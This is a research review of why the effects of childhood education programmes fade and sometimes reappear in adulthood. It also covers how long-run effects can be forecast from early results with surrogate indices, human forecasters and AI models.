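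Researchers also seem to have been more likely to measure an outcome again if its initial effect was larger. Outcomes that they measured again in the first two years had an average initial effect of 0.20 SD, compared with 0.15 SD for all outcomes. If researchers drop the measures that showed no early effect, they can't find out whether one would have appeared later.

Selective reporting can also make a small, steady effect, or no effect at all, look like a sleeper effect. Suppose a programme does nothing, and researchers test 16 adult outcomes at the 5% level. The chance that at least one will be statistically significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, though it is lower when the outcomes are related, as they usually are. If third-grade test scores showed no effect and the researchers focus their report on the significant adult outcome, the programme will seem to have had a sleeper effect.

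Small trials add to the problem because only large estimates can reach significance in them. The average trial in the collection started with 916 participants. If 733 of them remain in adulthood, an estimate has to be about 0.15 SD to be significant. Hart and colleagues give 0.21 SD, which is closer to the true effect a trial would need for a good chance of detecting it. In a study the size of Perry, the significance threshold is about 0.35 SD. If true adult effects are usually below 0.10 SD, most of the significant results from such trials will be overestimates, even when the programme did help.

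Hart and colleagues' data partly support this concern. Less precise studies reported larger adult effects (p = 0.02), and adjusting for precision cut the average effects at the different measurement times by 40% to 90%. That adjustment is known to overcorrect, however, and other checks gave conflicting results. One version of a statistical model for selective reporting implied that the average adult effect was too low, while a more detailed version implied that it was too high by about half.

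More long follow-ups would help, provided researchers don't use early results to choose which programmes to follow. Hart and colleagues suggest tracing participants in existing trials through administrative records, as Chetty and colleagues did with tax data for STAR and Moving to Opportunity. Hart and colleagues would include programmes whose effects had faded and programmes that never seemed to have any.

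## Why do effects fade, and how could benefits appear later?

Effects seem to fade mainly because comparison children soon learn what the programme taught. Forgetting probably contributes, and the way tests work may explain a little of the fading. Researchers have tested most of these explanations against data. The explanations for late benefits are weaker, because researchers mostly proposed them after seeing that a programme's participants had done well as adults.

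### Catch-up and forgetting

Young children learn so fast that a comparison group can close a large gap within a year or two. *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) reports that comparison children in the Building Blocks maths trial improved by about 1 SD a year from preschool to the end of first grade. At that pace, the programme's lead of 0.63 SD equalled seven or eight months of ordinary learning.

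If catch-up causes fade-out, effects should shrink fastest for skills that schools soon teach to everyone. The 2020 review by Bailey and colleagues describes a tutoring programme that gave first-graders a lot of practice at quick arithmetic. Two years after it ended, the comparison children did as well as the tutored children on the same test.

Some researchers think "catch-up" is a better and more positive name for fade-out. Bailey, Watts and Hart disagree in Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* (2026), because once the groups are level, the programme children know no more than they would have known without it. If the programme was for poor children, both groups probably still trail better-off children.

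Forgetting can contribute even while everyone's scores are rising. Campbell and Frey showed this in 1970 with a model in which people who know more have more to forget, and people who know less have more left to learn. As an invented example, suppose programme children know 60 of 100 maths facts and comparison children know 40. Over the next year, each child forgets 10% of the facts they know and learns 40% of those they don't:

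- programme children: 60 − 6 + 16 = 70
- comparison children: 40 − 4 + 24 = 60

Both groups have improved, but the gap has halved from 20 facts to 10. Without forgetting it would have been 12, so forgetting accounts for 2 of the 10 facts by which the gap shrank.

Kang and colleagues (2018) looked for forgetting in the Building Blocks data by comparing children's answers at the end of preschool with their answers a year later. The programme children had forgotten more than the comparison children, and this extra forgetting accounted for about a quarter of that year's fade-out. The true share could be higher, because this method misses anything that children forgot and relearned in between.

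Hojman, in the *Web Appendix to "New Evidence for an Old Puzzle"*, part of a 2016 dissertation, tested forgetting against the possibility that children who have been to preschool gain less from starting school. In simplified form, his model is:

skill after a year of school = a × earlier skill + b × school − c × skill gained at preschool − d × (preschool and school)

The term c is the extra speed at which preschool skills decay, and d is the reduction in what school adds for children who have already been to preschool. In Perry, every child who went to preschool also went on to school, so the data can't separate c from d. Hojman therefore used the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial in which some children had a gap between preschool and school. When the model allowed for both explanations, he found no evidence that faster decay was a major cause of fade-out. His results are for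 cognitive tests, so they may not apply to behaviour.

### When school repeats the material

A programme may teach children early what school would have taught them later. Suppose a skill takes four units of teaching to master. The comparison children get two units in each of two years, while the programme children get three in the first year and one in the second. The programme children are ahead after one year, but the two groups are level after two, even though the programme children have forgotten nothing.

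Effects may fade because programme children sit through lessons on things they already know. This is plausible, since American kindergarten teachers spend little time on advanced material. But if repetition were the main cause, the highest achievers should lose most of their gains, because they have the least left to learn in class. The 2020 review reports that effects often fade by similar amounts for high and low achievers.

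A result from the Building Blocks trial also counts against repetition as the main cause of fade-out. Some comparison children finished preschool at the same level in maths as the programme children, but learned more over the next year. The difference was almost as large as the whole fade-out effect. Repetitive lessons should have held back both groups, since they started the year at the same level. The comparison children had reached that level without the extra teaching, so perhaps they were quicker learners or had more help at home.

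The Building Blocks researchers also tried to reduce repetition by training kindergarten and first-grade teachers in some schools to build on the preschool lessons. Maths scores at the end of first grade were somewhat higher in those schools, though the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers did not give this training to teachers in the comparison schools, so it is unclear whether it preserved the preschool gains or just improved later teaching.

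### Can the tests themselves create fade-out?

If a programme teaches material close to its own test, the posttest will overstate what children have learned. In a meta-analysis, Cheung and Slavin (2016) found that effects were about twice as large on researcher-made tests as on independent ones. A study that used its own test at posttest and a standard one later could therefore report fade-out even if the programme's effect had not changed. Teachers also seem to teach to whichever test is in use. When American school districts replaced a test, scores fell sharply the next year and then slowly recovered.

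Preparing children for a narrow test can't explain all fade-out. Watts and colleagues still found fade-out when they matched outcomes on the same measure. Effects also fade after preschool programmes that fill several hours a day, and these programmes are unlikely to prepare children only for one narrow test.

Elizabeth Cascio and Douglas Staiger studied a different problem, in *Knowledge, Tests, and Fadeout in Educational Interventions* (2012). On some tests scores spread out as children get older, so the same lead in points becomes a smaller effect in SD. Suppose programme children stay exactly 5 points ahead:

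- when the SD is 10 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 SD
- when the SD is 20 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD

Half the effect seems to have faded, but the lead in points is the same.

Cascio and Staiger found that the growing spread of test scores explained little of the fade-out after early programmes, especially just after a programme ends, when effects fade fastest. The Building Blocks lead, measured in SD, shrank to 40% of its original size in two years. If the lead in points had stayed constant, the spread of scores would have had to grow to two and a half times its original size in that time. On a scale that allows comparison between ages, the lead shrank in points too. A wider spread also cannot explain why the lead in Tennessee became a deficit.

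The choice of units affects how serious fade-out looks. Children's scores rise by more than 1 SD a year in kindergarten but by less than a third of that in middle school. An effect that falls from 0.30 to 0.10 SD between those ages could therefore represent about the same number of months of learning at both ages. This is a reason for caution about slow declines over many years, but it doesn't explain why effects often halve in the first year.

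### "Skills beget skills"

Cunha and Heckman's model, published in 2007, has two main parts. "Self-productivity" means that skills last and help to build others, as when a child uses counting to learn addition. "Dynamic complementarity" means that children with more skill gain more from the same later teaching. A simplified version is:

skill next year = a × skill now + b × teaching + c × skill now × teaching

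If two groups get the same teaching, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

gap next year = (a + c × teaching) × gap now

Suppose a is 0.7 and every child gets one unit of teaching. If c is 0.3, a lead of 0.30 SD lasts in full. If c is 0.1, the lead falls to 0.24 SD. If c is −0.3, the lead falls to 0.12 SD because later teaching helps children who know less more than it helps those who know more. Economists call this dynamic substitutability.

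People who cite the model in support of early programmes usually have the first case in mind. The pooled Building Blocks trials look more like the last case, because the average effect fell from 0.26 to 0.10 SD in a year. Fade-out is therefore stronger evidence against the optimistic numbers people put into the model than against the model itself. Cunha is an author of the 2020 review, which concludes that a lead will generally fade, whether c is positive or negative, unless the programme children also get more investment later. But because the model can fit growth, persistence or fade-out, it makes no clear prediction unless someone measures its terms in advance.

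Fade-out also weakens the evidence often cited for the view that early skills build later ones. Children who are good at maths when they start school tend to be good at it years later. If the early skill were the cause, about 40% of a maths programme's effect should remain after five years. In trials, the effect falls by about 60% a year, which would leave only 0.4⁵, or 1%, after five years. If the correlations were causal, early maths teaching should also improve later reading about as much as early reading teaching does, which is hard to believe. More likely, lasting differences in ability or surroundings keep the same children ahead.

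If dynamic complementarity is strong, better schools should preserve early gains. The best evidence comes from Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson (2019), who studied American school districts where courts had ordered higher spending. They found that Head Start did more for children's later education and earnings when they went on to better-funded schools. In Denmark, by contrast, a preschool programme and a nurse-visiting scheme each raised later education, but children who received both gained no more than those who received only one.

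Other tests have mostly found little sign that better later schooling helps early gains last. Using an experiment that assigned children to classrooms at random each year, Pedro Carneiro and colleagues found that the benefit of an effective teacher faded just as much when the next teacher was also effective. A meta-analysis by Bailey and others found that, on average, early effects lasted no better when children went on to better schooling, but most of its studies had not assigned the later schooling at random.

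Classmates may matter more for whether effects last. *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow?* (List and Uchida, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned preschool places, then randomly assigned the same children's elementary-school classmates. The effects faded less for children with enough classmates who had also been offered preschool. Perhaps teachers could move faster in those classes, or the children learned from one another. If this holds elsewhere, a trial that offers places to a few children in each school could make a programme's effects look less lasting than they would be if everyone attended.

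### Which skills should last?

The 2017 paper by Bailey and colleagues proposes that a lasting effect requires what they call a "trifecta" skill, which meets three criteria:

- It is malleable, meaning that a programme can change it.
- It is fundamental, meaning that later skills or success in life depend on it.
- Children would not learn it anyway.

General intelligence is fundamental but hard to change. Teaching a child to name a picture in an intelligence test is easy but does little for the child's later life. Counting and letter recognition are teachable and important, but nearly all children soon learn them at school. Many skills are like these, because schools already try to teach whatever is useful and teachable.

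The paper's list of candidates includes fractions, algebra, job skills and motivation to study. A preschool could teach almost nothing on the list, except to children in very poor conditions. In Jamaica and Guatemala, for example, trials that gave undernourished children better food, sometimes with play and stimulation, had lasting effects on intelligence.

The criteria explain some well-known failures but predict results less well. They imply that gains in vocabulary should outlast gains in knowing the alphabet, but Rosengarten and colleagues did not find this. One of the beliefs on the list is pupils' sense of their own worth when they face negative stereotypes. Short writing exercises aimed at this belief raised Black pupils' grades for two years in an early trial, but larger trials found no consistent benefit.

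Stricter tests are difficult because nobody has a good way to measure how fundamental or malleable a skill is. Without such a measure, researchers can always decide after an effect has faded that the skill must have failed one of the criteria.

### Unmeasured skills and outcomes that come later

Researchers most often explain late benefits by supposing that a programme improved something they did not measure, such as motivation, and that this gain lasted. If so, better measures should explain more of the adult effect. But Education Next reports that measured changes in IQ, achievement, behaviour and maturity fall far short of explaining the adult effects of Perry and other early programmes. Some economists call the unexplained part "dark matter".

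Gains in social and emotional skills, the most popular explanation for later benefits, fade about as fast as cognitive gains in the first year. Some unmeasured skill could still be responsible, but this will be hard to test until someone identifies the skill and measures it in a new trial.

Some benefits appear late because there was nothing to measure earlier, as with earnings and many illnesses. The United States introduced food stamps, which help poor families buy food, county by county in the 1960s and 1970s. Hilary Hoynes and colleagues (2016) found fewer signs of heart disease in middle age among people whose counties had the programme from before they were born than among those whose counties adopted it later in their childhood. A health check at age six would probably have shown little of this benefit. The lack of anything to measure earlier explains the delay, but the two groups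 must still have differed in the years between, whether in their bodies, skills or circumstances.

### Doors that open at the right moment

A temporary gain can have permanent results if it comes when someone is about to get or lose an opportunity. A pupil whose scores rise for one year might get into a better school and benefit from being there long after the extra knowledge has gone. If this explanation is right, timing will matter, and the benefit will depend on what the opportunity provides.

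Chicago's schools doubled algebra class time for ninth-graders who had scored below a cut-off on an eighth-grade maths test. Kalena Cortes and Joshua Goodman (2014) compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off, who should have been very similar. The extra algebra raised high-school graduation by 12 percentage points and college enrolment by 11. It also raised scores on a college entrance test taken in eleventh grade, but by more in the verbal part than in maths, so algebra knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the benefit. Passing a compulsory course on time may have kept pupils on track, though the longer lessons could also have improved the teaching.

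Financial aid is a clearer case because it doesn't teach students anything. In California, eligibility depended on a grade threshold that changed from year to year and that families did not know. Students just above the threshold were 5.6 percentage points more likely than those just below it to enter the more selective four-year colleges. They were also more likely to graduate, and some groups earned more 14 years after high school.

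These studies show that such doors exist for teenagers. For preschool, researchers have mostly inferred them after the fact. The Abecedarian Project, an intensive early programme in North Carolina, reduced the share of children who repeated a grade from 58% to 34%, which might have helped them later. But its effect on IQ also lasted, so it is hard to tell which of the two led to later benefits. Boston's preschools had no detectable effect on grade repetition or special education, so those doors probably don't explain their later benefits. The preschools did lead more teenagers to take a college entrance test, but that was itself a late effect that needs explaining.

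The effect of an early opportunity can also shrink when it depends on a long chain of later events. If a programme raises a child's chance of entering a better school by 20 percentage points, and that school raises the chance of college by 20 points, the programme's effect on college through this route is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 points. If places at the better school are limited, some of that gain comes at the expense of other children.

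### A network of small effects

Martin Woodhead suggested in 1988 that a programme's effects might work like a relay race, in which one skill fades after passing its advantage to another. Bailey, Watts, Hart and Yu developed a broader version in 2024, called Large Interconnected Network Theory. Hart and colleagues explain that it treats skills, relationships and surroundings as a network in which each part slightly affects many others. An effect on one skill fades, but some of it spreads to other parts of the network. For example, a reading course might lead a child to enjoy books and so learn more in other subjects.

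A network of two skills shows how this works. Suppose that each year, each skill keeps 0.5 of its own effect and passes on 0.2 of it to the other:

new effect on a skill = 0.5 × its own effect + 0.2 × the other skill's effect

A programme raises the first skill by 0.30 SD and leaves the second unchanged. After a year, the effect is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 SD on the first skill and 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 SD on the second. The table continues the calculation.

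| Years since posttest | Targeted skill (SD) | Other skill (SD) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.103 |

The effect on the targeted skill falls by 71% in two years, but the sum of the effects across the network falls by only 51%. A researcher who tested only the targeted skill would miss the part of the effect that had spread. The sum still shrinks by 30% a year, so in a network this small almost nothing would remain by adulthood.

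An effect can last longer in a larger network of skills. Suppose there are 50 skills, and each year every skill keeps 0.5 of its effect and passes 0.01 of it to each of the other 49. The total effect then shrinks by 1% a year. If a programme raises ten of the skills by 0.30 SD, the effect on those ten falls to 0.18 SD after one year and 0.12 SD after two. After ten years, the effect is about 0.05 SD on each of the 50 skills, including the 40 the programme never targeted. If the programme had raised only one skill, the effect on each would be about 0.005 SD, so on this theory broad programmes should have larger late effects than narrow ones.

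The theory also predicts that adult effects will be about as large as what remains after a year or two, which is roughly what Hart and colleagues found across 29 programmes. Their simulation of the network largely reproduced the observed pattern. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because the researchers who proposed the theory already knew that most effects fade, and the comparison with the simulation was exploratory. The results also depend on how much each skill keeps and passes on. In the 50-skill example, if each skill passed on 0.005 instead of 0.01, the total would shrink by about a quarter each year and the adult effect would almost disappear.

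Hart and colleagues want researchers to test the theory with predictions made in advance. Researchers could, for example, estimate the links between skills from one set of trials, then use them to forecast the adult effects in another set before anyone has measured those effects.

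## Can early results predict the long-run effect?

Early results can predict a long-run effect if researchers know how the early measures relate to the later outcome, and if the programme has no important effects that those measures miss. In a California job programme, eighteen months of data were enough to predict the average effect on employment over nine years. But across nine trials in poorer countries, the same method gave estimates that were too low by 0.05 SD on average, which is about the entire effect that a typical childhood programme has in adulthood.

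People who forecast long-run effects from their own judgement do not consistently beat simple rules. AI models forecast the results of new trials fairly well, but nobody seems to have tested them separately on effects that take many years to appear.

### Surrogates and the surrogate index

A surrogate is an early indicator that researchers use in place of a long-run outcome. For example, cancer researchers may measure whether a drug shrinks tumours because it would take years to learn whether patients live longer.

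A single surrogate can easily mislead. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from online advertising. People who click on an informative advert often buy the product, but a misleading advert can attract plenty of clicks without selling anything, so clicks alone are an unreliable surrogate for sales. An advertiser who also measured how long people stayed on the website would be more likely to notice the difference. Similarly, a school can raise one test score by teaching to the test, but would find it harder to raise several different scores that way.

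Athey and colleagues combine several surrogates into a surrogate index, which is the long-run outcome that the surrogates together predict. The method needs two sets of data:

- The experimental data cover the new programme. They include who took part (W), people's backgrounds (X) and their early results (S). They don't include the long-run outcome (Y), which usually hasn't happened yet.
- The observational data cover other people, for whom researchers already have the long-run outcome. They include X, S and Y, but not who took part in a programme.

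Researchers use the observational data to estimate the average long-run outcome for people with a given background and given early results:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Here E means the average, and the bar means "among people with these values". Researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

predicted long-run effect = programme group's average index − comparison group's average index

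This gives the right answer on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, ⊥ means "is unrelated to", and P is the dataset a person comes from. Y(1) and S(1) are a person's results with the programme, and Y(0) and S(0) are their results without it.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1), given X, in the experiment | Among people with the same background, those who joined the programme would have done no better or worse than the others anyway |
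| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment | Among people with the same background and early results, those in the programme do no better or worse in the long run |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same background and early results lead to the same long-run outcomes in both sets of data |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Surrogacy is much harder to defend, and researchers can't test it with these two datasets because neither includes both W and Y.

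Surrogacy is especially doubtful for treatments that continue. Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, give the example of medicine that people take regularly, which keeps affecting their health after any early measurement. The Moving to Opportunity vouchers raise the same problem. If children benefit from each extra year in a better neighbourhood, their results after one year don't include the benefits of later years.

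Comparability is harder to defend for longer forecasts. To predict a preschool's effect on earnings at 40, researchers need data on people who went to preschool more than 35 years ago. The link between schooling and pay may have changed since then. An index built on data from men of the Perry generation, who could get good car-industry jobs without a high-school diploma, might undervalue a diploma for children today.

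### A worked example

Suppose a preschool programme raises maths scores by 0.20 SD and reading scores by 0.10 SD. In the observational data, people who scored 1 SD higher in maths as children earn 10% more as adults, and those who scored 1 SD higher in reading earn 5% more. If these relationships are straight lines, researchers can multiply each effect by its link with earnings and add the results:

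predicted effect on earnings = (0.20 × 10%) + (0.10 × 5%) = 2.5%

Now suppose the programme also makes children more persistent, which raises their earnings by another 3%, but nobody measured persistence. The true effect is 5.5%, and the index captures less than half of it. Surrogacy fails because a child from the programme will earn more than a comparison child with the same test scores. If unmeasured soft skills explain some of the late benefits of preschool, an index built on test scores will underestimate those benefits in the same way.

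The index can also be too high. Suppose the programme works only through test scores, but the link between maths and earnings partly reflects family background. Well-off parents may help their children with maths and later help them find good jobs. If better maths by itself raises earnings by only 4% per SD, the true effect is:

true effect on earnings = (0.20 × 4%) + (0.10 × 5%) = 1.3%

The index predicted almost twice that. The surrogacy assumption fails here too, though less obviously. When a programme child and a comparison child have the same maths score, the comparison child is more likely to have had help from home. That help will probably continue, so the comparison child can expect to earn more.

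Fade-out causes the same kind of error. An index built on posttest scores would give the same weight to a lead that comes from a programme, which will probably shrink, as to the more lasting lead of a child who is good at maths without one. It would probably have forecast good results for Tennessee's preschool programme. Researchers could reduce this error by measuring the surrogates a year or two after the programme, when much of the fading has happened.

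Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. If the programme in the example had both the unmeasured benefit and the inflated maths link, its true effect would be 4.3%. The index would then be closer to the true effect than if the programme had only the unmeasured benefit, even though more of the index's assumptions would be wrong. One accurate forecast is therefore only weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

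### California's GAIN experiment

In the late 1980s, the research firm MDRC ran a randomised trial of GAIN, a California programme to help people on welfare find work. Riverside County encouraged people to take any job they could find, an approach called "work-first". Other counties emphasised training more. Riverside became well known because it had the largest effects on earnings.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on the Riverside trial, where researchers had tracked the employment of 4,405 people in the programme group and 1,040 in the comparison group for nine years. They set the later results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in each quarter as surrogates. For the observational data, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored who had been in the programme.

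Over the nine years, Riverside's programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The table shows what an evaluator would have predicted with less data. The simple forecast is that the average effect so far will continue.

| Data used | Simple forecast (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
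| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With eighteen months of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true figure, while the simple forecast was almost double it. The programme's effect had faded from about 12 points in the first eighteen months to about 2 points in the last eighteen (figures worked back from the simple forecasts). The simple forecast made no allowance for fading, but the index did, because early employment in the other counties only partly predicted later employment.

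The index was much too low with three or six months of data. Athey and colleagues tested surrogacy against the full nine years of results, and it clearly failed for such short periods. People in the programme went on to work more than comparison people with the same results in the first few months. With eighteen months of data, that difference fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

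The index also gave a more precise estimate than the nine-year results, because it leaves out chance variation in later employment. Athey and colleagues put the reduction in the standard error at 35%, though the figures in their table (0.6 points against 1.2) imply about half. The standard error does not account for mistakes in the assumptions, so if the surrogates missed an important effect of the programme, the estimate would be wrong despite its precision.

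### How much does the GAIN result prove?

The nine-year average includes the eighteen months of data already used in the index, which account for about 30% of the total effect. Leaving them out gives a fairer test. The index's estimate is still impressive, implying an effect of about 5.0 points over the remaining seven and a half years, against a true figure of about 5.3.

But an accurate average can hide a steep decline. To predict whether the programme would still be helping people in its ninth year, an official would need a separate index for that year. GAIN was also a relatively easy case, because the main surrogate and the outcome both measured employment. Predicting adult earnings from preschool test scores is harder, because the wait is much longer and test scores measure something different from earnings.

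Comparability did not hold when tested. Over the nine years, employment was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same background and the same results in the first eighteen months, a statistically significant difference. This may have biased the forecast only slightly. If, say, Riverside's worse job market lowered employment equally in both groups, the difference would cancel when researchers subtracted one group's average from the other's. But the forecast would be biased if the job market mattered more for people who had found work early, since the programme group had more of them.

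The assumptions matter a great deal even when the forecast turns out well. When Athey and colleagues dropped surrogacy but kept the other two assumptions, the first eighteen months of results were consistent with a nine-year effect anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The early results alone therefore could not have ruled out serious harm.

GAIN also shows how early results can mislead someone choosing between programmes. Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman compared work-first with training in *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (2006) and found that the early lead of work-first shrank with time. This comparison is less secure than the trial's main results. People were randomly assigned to GAIN within each county, but they were not randomly assigned to counties, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the counties.

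An official using the surrogate index after eighteen months would have cut Riverside's forecast from 11.7 to 6.1 points. But the official would also have needed a good forecast for training, whose benefits often come later. The index might underestimate those benefits, because employment records wouldn't show skills that haven't yet led to a job.

Athey and colleagues report that a single index also predicted the differences in long-run effects between the GAIN counties, which suggests that missing skills were not a serious problem there. They want researchers to build a library of indices, each tested against the long-run results of several programmes of the same type. That would be more convincing than a single success, but an index that works for job programmes may not work for preschools.

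### Tests on other programmes

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on nine long trials in development economics. For each trial, they estimated the long-run effect from the actual outcomes and again from a surrogate index. They tried different surrogates, different observational data and several statistical methods, including a new one for choosing surrogates.

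Whichever method Bernard and colleagues used, the index tended to underestimate positive long-run effects, by 0.05 SD on average. They think the main reasons are missing surrogates and errors in the model that predicts the long-run outcome. The bias seemed smaller for simpler programmes, though the evidence was only suggestive. It was no smaller when the model predicted outcomes more accurately in the observational data. That makes sense, because a model can accurately predict who will earn more and still miss one of the ways a programme raises earnings.

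A bias of 0.05 SD matters little if the true effect is 0.50 SD, but adult effects in Hart and colleagues' review of childhood programmes averaged only about 0.04 SD. If the bias were similar for those programmes, an index could easily predict that a typical programme has no benefit.

The index made up for some of this with greater precision. Its standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the actual long-run results. Whether that is worth the bias depends on the size of the trial. The typical error of an estimate that has both bias and noise is:

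typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a small trial's long-run results have a standard error of 0.08 SD. The index's standard error would be about 0.04 SD, and adding a bias of 0.05 SD gives a typical error of about 0.065 SD, so the index would be slightly more accurate than the long-run results. In a larger trial whose long-run results have a standard error of 0.04 SD, the index's typical error would be about 0.054 SD, so it would be better to wait for the long-run results.

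Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an index estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This could be useful for programmes like those they studied, but it is risky as a general rule. The suggestion rests on an average across nine trials, and trials that last long enough to test the method may be unusual. Tennessee's preschool programme shows how early scores could make a forecast too high. If the index tends to shrink every estimate towards zero, it would also make harmful programmes look less harmful than they are.

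The length of the forecast may also affect its accuracy. In an earlier paper with the same title, Bernard tested the index on a Colombian programme whose payments to families depended on their children's schooling. The index predicted effects well over five years but poorly over ten, because fewer of the useful surrogates were available for the longer forecast. The nine-trial study did not settle whether the bias grows with time.

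Apart from any bias, forecasts seem to get noisier over longer periods. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard corrected the predictions from the nine-trial study for bias and compared their errors over periods from one to twenty years. The noise increased gradually and roughly in a straight line, though the data might not have revealed a more complicated pattern.

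Bernard recommends combining a noisy forecast with what people already know about similar programmes. A standard way to do this is:

combined estimate = past average + weight × (forecast − past average)

weight = spread of past effects² ÷ (spread of past effects² + forecast error²)

Suppose, as an invented example, that adult effects of similar programmes average 0.04 SD, with a spread of 0.03 SD. An index predicts 0.15 SD for a new programme, with a typical error of 0.05 SD. The weight on the prediction is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.0025), or about 0.26, so the combined estimate is about 0.07 SD. If the index's typical error were 0.10 SD, the weight would fall to 0.08 and the combined estimate to about 0.05 SD. An official should therefore let a less reliable forecast change an estimate based on past programmes by less.

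### Why some long trials are still necessary

An index needs checking against real long-run results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 paper that used an index to decide whom to treat, is an encouraging case. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on the true long-term outcomes.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, stresses that validating an index requires at least some long experiments. A few may be enough to check how well an existing index forecasts, but building one entirely from experiments takes many more.

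To build an index that way, researchers compare programmes instead of people, checking whether programmes with larger effects on the surrogates also have larger effects on the long-run outcome. Differences in family background don't create this link, as they can in ordinary observational data. But an index with ten components would need at least ten long experiments, and many organisations have too few.

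Plotting estimated late effects against estimated early ones also gives a biased answer. If the programme group happens by chance to have abler children, for example, its early and late results will both look too good, which can create a link between them even if the programme did nothing. The weak link that Hart and colleagues found between posttest and adult effects could reflect the same bias.

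### Can people forecast long-run effects?

People can forecast the results of experiments to some extent. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but projects with higher average forecasts tended to have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people.

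*Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026) found that expertise made a bigger difference. It asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were much less accurate than the economists about both average outcomes and treatment effects.

In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects*, Bernard and Schoenegger (2024) tested whether people can predict long-run effects. They collected 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 people, covering seven trials that had measured effects after at least five years. The participants were academics, members of the public and people with good records on forecasting websites.

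The academics and experienced forecasters did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Extra information about the programme, the local setting or good forecasting methods did not detectably improve accuracy, but averaging many people's forecasts did.

In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a page on the funding website Manifund, Bernard reports that the experienced forecasters beat the academics on a score based on the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible. They did no better on central guesses alone. All the groups were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so. An official would therefore have gained little by asking them rather than the academics for a single number, but more by asking how wrong that number might be.

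Bernard failed to recruit the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted, and there were only seven trials. He also expected the surveys for all seven to take only about two hours, so people who spent weeks studying one programme might do better. Still, the result gives little reason to trust a quick expert opinion about what a programme will achieve in ten years.

People close to a programme can also forecast its effects badly. In *Long Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues revisited a randomised aid programme in Sierra Leone eleven years after it began. The programme had lasting benefits for local public goods and market activity, and modest ones for local institutions, but Sierra Leonean policymakers had expected it to do better.

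### Can AI models do better?

AI models can now forecast many experimental results with fairly small errors. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models researchers' registered study plans and asked them to predict the effects. The full sample contains 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all reporting randomised experiments.

Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose results came out after the model's reported knowledge cut-off. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, this left 862 effects from 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. The models had no web access. Vivalt also searched seminar abstracts, slides and news reports for earlier disclosures, and excluded any paper that had one. The models recalled some results from the excluded papers but reported recalling none from the papers that remained.

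GPT-6 Astra's forecasts missed the reported effect by a median of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always guessing the average effect from the other papers. The table compares forecasts by mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Forecast of the same 862 effects | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
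| Always zero | 0.040 |

Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the experiments, since even a perfect forecast of the true effect would differ from the measured one. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error fell to 0.015.

The models were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained the result only 65% of the time. The people in Bernard and Schoenegger's study were overconfident too, but they forecast different trials, so we can't tell from these two studies whether AI models judge their uncertainty better than people do.

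Vivalt also used an older collection of trials to compare the models' forecasts with forecasts based on earlier studies of the same kind of programme. The models' errors were smaller, but the older trials had larger effects. After Vivalt adjusted for this, GPT-6 Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Detailed research plans may make forecasting easier. Some of the plans included results from pilot studies, which would help a model predict the outcome. When Vivalt removed those papers and others with possible hints, 16 of the 21 remained. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error rose to 0.025, but the error from guessing the average of the other papers rose to 0.042, so the model was still more accurate.

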